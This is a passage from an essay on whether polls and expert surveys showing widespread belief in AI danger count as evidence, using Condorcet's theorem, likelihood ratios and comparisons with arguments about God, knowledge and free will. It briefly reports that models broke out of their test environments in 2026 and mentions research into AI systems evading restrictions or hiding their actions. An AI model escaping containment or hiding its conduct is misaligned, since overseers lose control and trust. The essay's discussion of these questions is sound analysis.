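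Suppose witnesses in separate cells all report the same miracle. They have not colluded, but a good illusion would fool all of them, and separating them does not remove that common cause. Suppose also that before reading the reports we gave the miracle one chance in a million and an illusion of this quality one in a thousand. The first few reports rule out the possibility that just one or two people were seeing things. After that, only the miracle and the illusion remain, and further reports cannot distinguish them because every witness would say the same thing in either case. The probability of a miracle rises to about one in a thousand and stays there, whether there are 50 witnesses or 50,000.

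Ahmed's argument has limits. Someone who initially thought a miracle more likely than such an illusion would end up believing in the miracle. A different kind of evidence can also help when more of the same kind would not. A witness underneath the tank, or one who helped build the stage, might be able to rule out a trick that would fool everybody in the cells.

Smith's isolated communities are in much the same position as the witnesses. The communities can't have copied their beliefs from one another, but they all looked at nature with human minds.

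### Intuitions about knowledge

Alvin Goldman, who devised the example of the guru and his unquestioning followers, later used Condorcet's theorem to defend the majority view on a kind of puzzle that the philosopher Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. In one such puzzle, a man sees what looks exactly like a sheep in a field and believes that there is a sheep in the field. He is looking at a dog, but there is a sheep out of sight behind a hill. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, yet most philosophers say that he does not know there is a sheep. In 2010, Goldman argued that this wide agreement is evidence that they are right.

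Palmira, in *How to Condorcet a Goldman*, sympathises with the idea but thinks the theorem's original premises are unrealistic here. One problem is whose opinions to count. Goldman preferred ordinary people, because philosophers have theories to defend. But when researchers put such a case to students at Rutgers University in 2001, 74% of Western students said that the person only believed and did not know, compared with 43% of East Asian students and 39% of those from the Indian subcontinent. The theorem would therefore have supported opposite answers in different groups. Goldman replied that the groups had different concepts of knowledge, but then a majority's opinion is evidence only about its own concept. Researchers who repeated the survey in the 2010s mostly did not find the difference, so this objection is weaker than it looked.

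The other problem is independence. Western students share a culture and have all read the same story, while professional philosophers share training and methods and discuss one another's work. Palmira therefore suggests replacing Condorcet's theorem with Dietrich and Spiekermann's, which allows for common causes and under which the majority is reliable only if the problem is easy. He is willing to grant that it is easy to see that the man in such a story lacks knowledge. But anyone who doubted the majority would also doubt that this is easy to see, so the revised theorem mainly helps those who already trust the majority.

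### Free will

Most people think they have free will. William Hunt (2024), in *Free Will*, mentions surveys in which 82% of Americans and 85% of Singaporeans said so. He does not rely on these surveys, because few of the respondents would have known what the dispute is about. He instead uses two surveys of philosophers, which is unusual for a common consent argument. In the 2020 survey, 1,758 out of 7,685 people answered the question about free will. About 78% of them accepted or leaned towards some form of free will, and 11% thought there was none.

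Hunt judges that agreement among informed people is between 1.5 and 3 times as likely if free will exists as if it does not. If the starting probability of free will is 50%, this ratio raises it to between 60% and 75%. He supports the ratio with several assumptions, including that evolution favours true beliefs and that people can feel themselves losing and regaining control. But evolution favours true beliefs mainly on subjects where mistakes are dangerous, such as food and predators, and a creature that wrongly thought its choices were free might survive just as well.

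The 78% also combines two groups who mean different things by free will. About 59% of respondents were compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Only 19% were libertarians, who in the usual sense of the term think that free choices cannot be determined in this way. Hunt's view is a form of libertarianism, but he words his claim so that both groups can accept it. As in the polls about AI, only the weaker claim has majority support.

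Mill's test gives a less clear result here than it does for religion. Many ordinary people believe that their choices are undetermined. Andrew Kissel thinks earlier attempts to explain this belief away have failed, and he proposes new ones, which have both strengths and weaknesses. One simple idea is that people don't notice any causes that determine their decisions and wrongly assume they would if there were any. Researchers have little direct evidence for this, but if it is plausible, it still lowers the likelihood ratio, because Mill's test requires only a possible cause.

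| Belief | Who agrees | How separate they are | Other possible causes | Reception among philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God exists | About 90% of people, by Braddock's estimate | Most belong to a few large traditions | Fear, upbringing, a tendency to see design | Almost none accepted the argument by 1967; a few have since revived it |
| Nature spirits exist | Nearly all isolated communities, according to Smith | Communities had no contact but share human psychology | A tendency to see minds in things | Hendricks thinks that present unbelief cancels it out |
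| The man with the sheep lacks knowledge | Most philosophers and most Western students surveyed | Philosophers share training; the students share a culture | Training and culture | Palmira rejects the original version and proposes a weaker one |
| People have free will | About 78% of philosophers who answered in 2020 | All belong to one profession | The experience of choosing | Hunt concedes that such arguments normally count as fallacies |

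### How belief in AI danger compares

A smaller majority believes that AI is dangerous than believes in God, and only the weaker versions of the AI claim have majority support. The belief is also very recent. Kelly could point out that people keep their religion through decades of experience, but hardly anyone has held a view about AI for that long, and American concern about AI has already fallen and recovered since 2023.

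AI risk also has no equivalent of Smith's isolated communities. Nearly everyone who has heard of AI learned of it through the same connected media, which also carry the warnings. Ahmed's example suggests that a reader should look instead for agreement between people with different kinds of evidence. If engineers who had tested AI systems, officials who had tried to regulate them and economists who had studied the companies' incentives all reached the same conclusion for their own reasons, their agreement would be stronger evidence than another thousand respondents who had read the news.

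Films, general pessimism and dislike of technology companies could also explain the belief, and by Mill's standard these weaken the presumption in its favour. As in the butler case, someone who knew that the leaders of AI companies had invented the danger to market their products would give no weight to the alarm their warnings caused, even if others reasonably believed them. Nobody has shown that the leaders did this.

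Belief in AI danger is in one respect better evidence than belief in God or nature spirits. People are not born with it, so natural selection can't have produced it directly, although an inborn fear of powerful strangers may contribute. News of real events, such as the models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, helped change people's minds. This kind of cause doesn't rebut the presumption the way fear of the weather does, because the news would probably have been different if the models had behaved differently.

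Even defenders of common consent claim only a modest effect when they give numbers. Meierding's ratio is 3 and Hunt's is at most 3, whereas Condorcet's premises can produce ratios in the billions for a single poll. People have had far longer to think about God than about AI, and there is no obvious reason why agreement about AI should be stronger evidence than agreement about God.

The main difference is that researchers keep learning new facts about AI. Philosophers don't expect an experiment to settle whether God exists or whether the man in the field knows there is a sheep. Nobody could observe human extinction and report it, but researchers can find out whether AI systems evade restrictions or hide what they are doing, and whether methods of controlling them still work as the systems become more capable. A majority that formed in response to such results would be better evidence than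 the present one, but a reader could also consult the results herself.

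## How much weight the majority deserves

A reader who can consult the research herself may still use a poll as evidence that AI is dangerous, to answer anyone who calls the worry eccentric, or to judge which policies voters will accept. Condorcet's premises matter only for the first use.

### Polls as a reply and as a guide to policy

An accurate poll is enough to refute the claim, sometimes made, that only cranks worry about extinction from AI, even if the worried are a minority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction likely, and a view that common isn't eccentric, whether or not it is true. Surveys of specialists can serve the same purpose. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the leader of a series of surveys of AI researchers writes that people have often said nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and that even researchers' uncertain guesses disprove this.

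Calling worry about AI risk contrary to common sense is an argument from majority belief. Someone who relies on it and then learns that most people see a danger should either drop it or accept that it now supports the other side. But removing an objection to a claim doesn't give a reason to believe it. Kelly notes that philosophers since Socrates have rarely counted conflict with popular opinion against a view, so they would see little need for this reply. It matters more in politics, where a reputation for eccentricity can keep an issue off the agenda.

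For policy, the most useful polls ask about policy directly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half said the same about promoting innovation. CBS News found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many specialists seem to agree. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

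AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of voters on AI safety rules, sets out the arguments on both sides of the dispute about extinction and says that it "measures where voters stand while that dispute remains open". A government can act on such results without deciding who is right. Voters' competence and independence don't matter for this purpose, because a voter who copied her opinion from a neighbour has the same say as everyone else.

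Popular support doesn't make a policy work. A law whose only purpose is to prevent extinction does good only if the danger is real, no matter how many voters want it. Support also varies with the question asked. In a Rethink Priorities poll in April 2023, 51% of Americans backed a pause on some AI research, compared with about 60% in YouGov's polling that month. Rethink Priorities thinks its more neutral wording may explain the difference.

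### Missing evidence and misread evidence

Kelly gives two reasons to treat other people's beliefs as evidence. They may know something you don't, and you may have misjudged what you do know.

When other people know more than we do, we can use their belief as a substitute for the evidence behind it. The woman in the windowless office learned about the weather from her colleague's umbrella, but she can ignore the umbrella once she has looked at the sky. Someone who has avoided the news for years could learn from a poll that something has alarmed the public. A reader who has followed the resignations, the experts' warnings and the reports of escaped models already knows what alarmed people. The poll could still reflect evidence she hasn't seen, such as what millions of people have noticed while using AI, but that is probably a small part of what worries them.

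Mill called other people's opinions second-hand evidence, useful only for prompting a thinker to look for the reasons behind them. Kelly replies that a thinker who has all the reasons can still misjudge them. If you thought one horse had just won a race and everybody around you thought another had, you should doubt your own eyes, even though you all watched the same finish. The other spectators' opinions are higher-order evidence that you may have misjudged what you saw.

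A reader who has studied the case for AI danger and found it weak could use a check like this, because she may have missed something or be too fond of the technology. If most people who had studied the same case found it strong, she should become less sure of her verdict. But the spectators had all watched the race, whereas few poll respondents have thought through how an AI system might escape control and what it could do next. Most of their answers therefore aren't judgements of that case. The public may be a better check on simpler matters, such as whether the executives who issue warnings seem sincere.

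A majority is also far from unanimity. Kelly explains that a belief held by everyone couldn't be the product of one person's odd upbringing or assumptions. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 47% of respondents thought it unlikely that AI will destroy humanity, and their opinions are higher-order evidence too.

Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, sets a stricter test. She argues that people with no firm opinion should accept someone else's only if they have evidence that the other person is an expert on the subject, and should give up a firm opinion only for someone more expert than themselves. By this test, nobody should adopt a belief about AI because the public holds it. But the test is for when to take someone's word, and the opinions of non-experts can fail it and still be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, for example.

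Kelly accepts a strange consequence of his view, that baseless beliefs can become evidence. If everyone in a group independently makes the same mistake in a calculation, each should become more confident on hearing the others' answers, although none had a good reason for their own. Polls about AI could have a similar effect. Suppose some people become more worried because they read that 63% of Americans see a serious risk, and the share rises to 66% in the next poll. The extra three points contain no new information about AI, because the first poll caused them.

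### Counting the experts twice

Matheson imagines neighbours who all put out their recycling because Susan did. If a man treats each bin as a separate sign that the lorry is coming, he counts Susan's decision many times.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* reports that Jacob Coxon's posts about his resignation from Anthropic soon dominated headlines and cable news. Anyone who wrote later that month that both the experts and the public were alarmed may have been counting the experts' opinion twice, since the public may have been alarmed by that coverage.

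Suppose a reader gives the danger a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks the experts' warnings have a likelihood ratio of 4. Her odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%. If she then treats public alarm as a second piece of evidence with a ratio of 4, she reaches 16 to 19, or 46%. But if the public only repeats the experts, it would be alarmed after their warnings whether or not they were correct, so its alarm has a ratio of 1 and she should stay at 17%.

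In general, the second ratio must compare how probable public alarm was *given what the experts had already said*. If people are slightly more willing to believe true warnings than false ones, the ratio might be 1.2, which would raise her estimate to 20%. The order in which she learns things shouldn't affect the result. If she sees the poll first and gives it a ratio of 2 because some expert warning probably lies behind it, she should replace that 2 when she reads the warnings, not multiply it by 4.

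### How much a better judge counts for

Experts and the public sometimes disagree, and then a reader needs to know how many ordinary opinions one expert's is worth. In 1982, the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to combine independent votes from people of unequal competence. Each person's vote should have a weight of:

log(p/(1 − p))

The rule follows from the likelihood ratio of a single vote, p/(1 − p). The ratios of independent votes multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so adding these weights is the same as applying Bayes' theorem. As before, this assumes that p is the same whether AI is dangerous or safe.

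With natural logarithms, someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and someone who is right 51% of the time has a weight of 0.04, so the first person's vote counts as much as about 55 votes from people like the second. The vote of someone who is right 60% of the time counts as much as about 10 of those votes. Someone who does no better than a coin toss has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so her vote counts for the opposite answer.

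The rule can overturn a majority. A specialist who is right 90% of the time should outvote two colleagues who are each right 55% of the time, because the specialist's weight is 2.20 and their combined weight is 0.40. The three are then right 90% of the time, compared with 75% if their votes counted equally. If respondents to the Yahoo/YouGov poll were each right 51% of the time and fully independent, the margin of 106 people would have slightly less weight than two such specialists who agree with each other.

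Dependence among voters reduces the public's weight much further. Responses to YouGov's repeated question about AI suggested that a national sample contains at most about 170 effective voters. A 53–47 split among 170 people is a margin of about 10, and if each is right 51% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5. The sample would then carry roughly as much weight as one person who is right 60% of the time.

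The rule requires a known p, and nobody has a record of correct judgements about human extinction from which to estimate p. It therefore doesn't follow that specialists deserve a weight of 2.20. A specialist who would have called AI dangerous whatever the facts has a weight of zero, however much she knows.

### What AI researchers and forecasters estimate

In 2023, AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, writing to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. In four slightly different questions, it asked for the chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% on three of the questions and 10% on the other. The mean was much higher. Kestin and Soares report a mean of 16.2% on the most general question, which 1,321 people answered. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

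A vote of AI researchers on the one-in-ten claim would therefore have been close in 2023, and the claim would have lost on most versions of the question. A 5% chance of such an outcome is still alarming, so losing the vote wouldn't mean that researchers thought AI was safe. But anyone who takes the majority view as settling the question would have to conclude that AI was probably not dangerous in this sense.

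More recent surveys differ in what they count as a catastrophe. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked what one thing about AI worried people most. They deliberately didn't ask for probabilities, because they think such questions treat researchers as if they could see the future and hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers people who attended a summit on threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the latest results from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

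| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, 15% of those invited | Median chance of extinction or similar: 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers, 4% of those invited | 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 |
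| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* | February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100: 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI experts on a standing panel | Median chance that AI kills over 10% of people within five years, at some point before 2100: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The Delphi study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so its result, which looks the most alarming, could include a cyberattack that killed nobody. The standing panel's question, about a disaster that kills 10% of people, is closer to extinction, but such a disaster would still leave more than seven billion alive. Extinction must be less likely than a disaster on that scale, so the median expert probably rejects the one-in-ten claim even if AI advances quickly.

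The panel also allows a rare direct comparison with the public. The median expert put the chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at only 35%. The public was less alarmed than specialists on this question but seems to be more alarmed about extinction, since Rethink Priorities found a public median of about 15%, against 5% among specialists for most of AI Impacts' questions. The Oregon psychologists found that people likewise overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. The surveys differ too much in wording and date to establish this pattern for AI, but it would explain how the public can underrate the risk of ordinary AI accidents and overrate the risk of extinction.

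### Whether specialists meet Condorcet's conditions

Specialists know far more than the public about how AI systems work, but not necessarily about what the systems will do to the world. Many of AI Impacts' respondents had given little or very little thought to the effects of machines smarter than people, and they had the same 5% median as everyone else. AI Impacts takes this match as evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the result by replying more often. It is good evidence of that, but the respondents' lack of thought also means that much of the sample was guessing on a subject outside its own work. AI Impacts warns against treating the forecasts as highly reliable.

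Experts' estimates of AI risk also depend on how fast they expect AI to improve. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow, so an expert who misjudges the speed of progress will probably misjudge the risk too.

Selection bias is a problem for nearly all of these surveys. If 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, but researchers who thought this were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share among those invited would be only 18%. A bias that large seems unlikely for AI Impacts, which paid respondents and did not mention risk in its invitation. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so not many quit when they saw the questions about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*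 was more critical and drew attention to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate and report no comparable checks. They give the rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey. Only 4% of those invited supplied the answers they analysed.

Selection matters most among people who have chosen to work on the danger. Their median estimate of 25% may be higher because they understand the subject better, or because people who already found the arguments convincing were more likely to join the field. One commenter on the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a set of ideas, given them memos by central figures to read, and then polled them, so the resulting agreement would largely reflect who was invited and what they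 read. The audience at Kestin and Soares' Harvard event had also chosen to come, and their mean estimate at the start was 50.5%, three times the mean among AI researchers.

Shared training can also make judges agree, and AI models are an extreme case. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10%, and 90% of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much the same text, which probably included reports of human experts' estimates. Their agreement therefore deserves much less weight than Condorcet's reasoning would give to 241 independent judges, and another model's estimate would add almost no evidence.

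Human experts are much less uniform. AI Impacts' respondents gave answers from 0% to 100%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between panelists accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Most of those forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions, so the panel was not simply repeating what those leaders said. But people can disagree widely and still share a bias. If all AI researchers learned to be wary of dramatic predictions, all their estimates might be too low, and the spread would not reveal it.

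The lack of agreement among scientists that AI is dangerous is only weak evidence that it is safe. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court that excludes rumours and hunches even when they are informative. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and scientists took about another eighty years to reach a consensus. Suppose the chance that scientists would by now agree that AI is dangerous is 20% if it is and 1% if it isn't. A consensus would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 for danger, but the absence of one has a ratio of 80/99, or about 0.8, which lowers the odds of danger by only about a fifth.

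### What voters' other answers suggest

Many people who say that AI might end humanity treat it as a minor issue. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI among their top two issues. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and only 4% picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects on their own lives.

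People seldom examine beliefs they never use, so each answer deserves less weight if respondents give the issue low priority. Low priority doesn't imply that the danger is unreal, though, and it isn't limited to the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers worried most about malicious use, misuse and misinformation. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can sensibly worry more about harms that are almost certain.

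Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess what share of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, but only 9% held that view. Under the surprisingly popular method, an answer less common than people predict is probably wrong, so this result counts against extinction within a decade. But people may have overestimated other people's fears, or been unwilling to admit their own.

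Some people accept only a step of the argument for AI risk, and others accept only its conclusion. In 2023, 67% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but only 22% thought it was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Those answers are easy to reconcile, because a more intelligent machine might be harmless. The views of Yahoo/YouGov respondents who expected AI to destroy humanity but never to surpass human intelligence are harder to reconcile, unless they had human misuse in mind.

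Majorities can contradict themselves even when every voter is consistent. Suppose that extinction requires AI to become more capable than people, to act against them, and to defeat their attempts to stop it. If the public splits into three equal groups that each reject a different step and accept the other two, then two thirds of people accept each step, but everyone denies that all three will happen. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Condorcet's theorem would make all four majority verdicts nearly certain, although they can't all be true.

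A majority can fear an outcome even when most people doubt each route to it. If 25% of people fear that AI will escape control, another 20% that terrorists will use it to make a virus, and another 18% that it will start a nuclear war, then 63% fear that AI will destroy humanity, but three quarters of the public doubt even the most widely feared route. The 63% is therefore not evidence that AI systems will escape control. Quinnipiac's respondents were divided in this way between human misuse and AI acting on its own.

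### Likelihood ratios under different assumptions

The majority's weight as evidence depends mainly on how many separate sources people rely on and how reliable they are. The table below assumes that the public follows the majority of its sources, that the sources are independent, and that each is as likely to be right if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. The first two rows are exceptions, in which public alarm is equally likely whether AI is dangerous or safe. "Dangerous" again means a chance of extinction of at least one in ten.

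| Assumption | Chance of majority alarm if AI is dangerous | Chance if AI is safe | Likelihood ratio | A 10% probability becomes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People follow alarming sources that the reader has already weighed | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% | None |
| People are usually alarmed by new technology | 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% | None |
| Five sources, each right 55% of the time | 59% | 41% | 1.5 | 14% | Weak |
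| Five sources, each right 60% of the time | 68% | 32% | 2.2 | 19% | Weak |
| Five sources, each right 70% of the time | 84% | 16% | 5.1 | 36% | Moderate |
| Fifteen sources, each right 70% of the time | 95% | 5% | 19 | 68% | Strong |

For someone who has not followed the subject, majority belief in AI risk seems to warrant a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2. The belief most plausibly rests on five separate sources, and nobody has shown that sources on an unprecedented danger are right much more than half the time. A reader who already knows the experts' warnings and the news should use a ratio close to 1, perhaps 1.1 or 1.2 to allow for what other people have noticed for themselves. The ratio would be below 1 if people were more easily alarmed by harmless technologies than by dangerous ones, but the record of public alarm about past technologies is too patchy to establish this.

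The last row would require something like engineers, regulators and economists separately agreeing, with each group having a good record on related questions. All the ratios also depend on the assumption that most people would accept the one-in-ten claim if a pollster asked them. If a reader doubts this, her ratio should be closer to 1.
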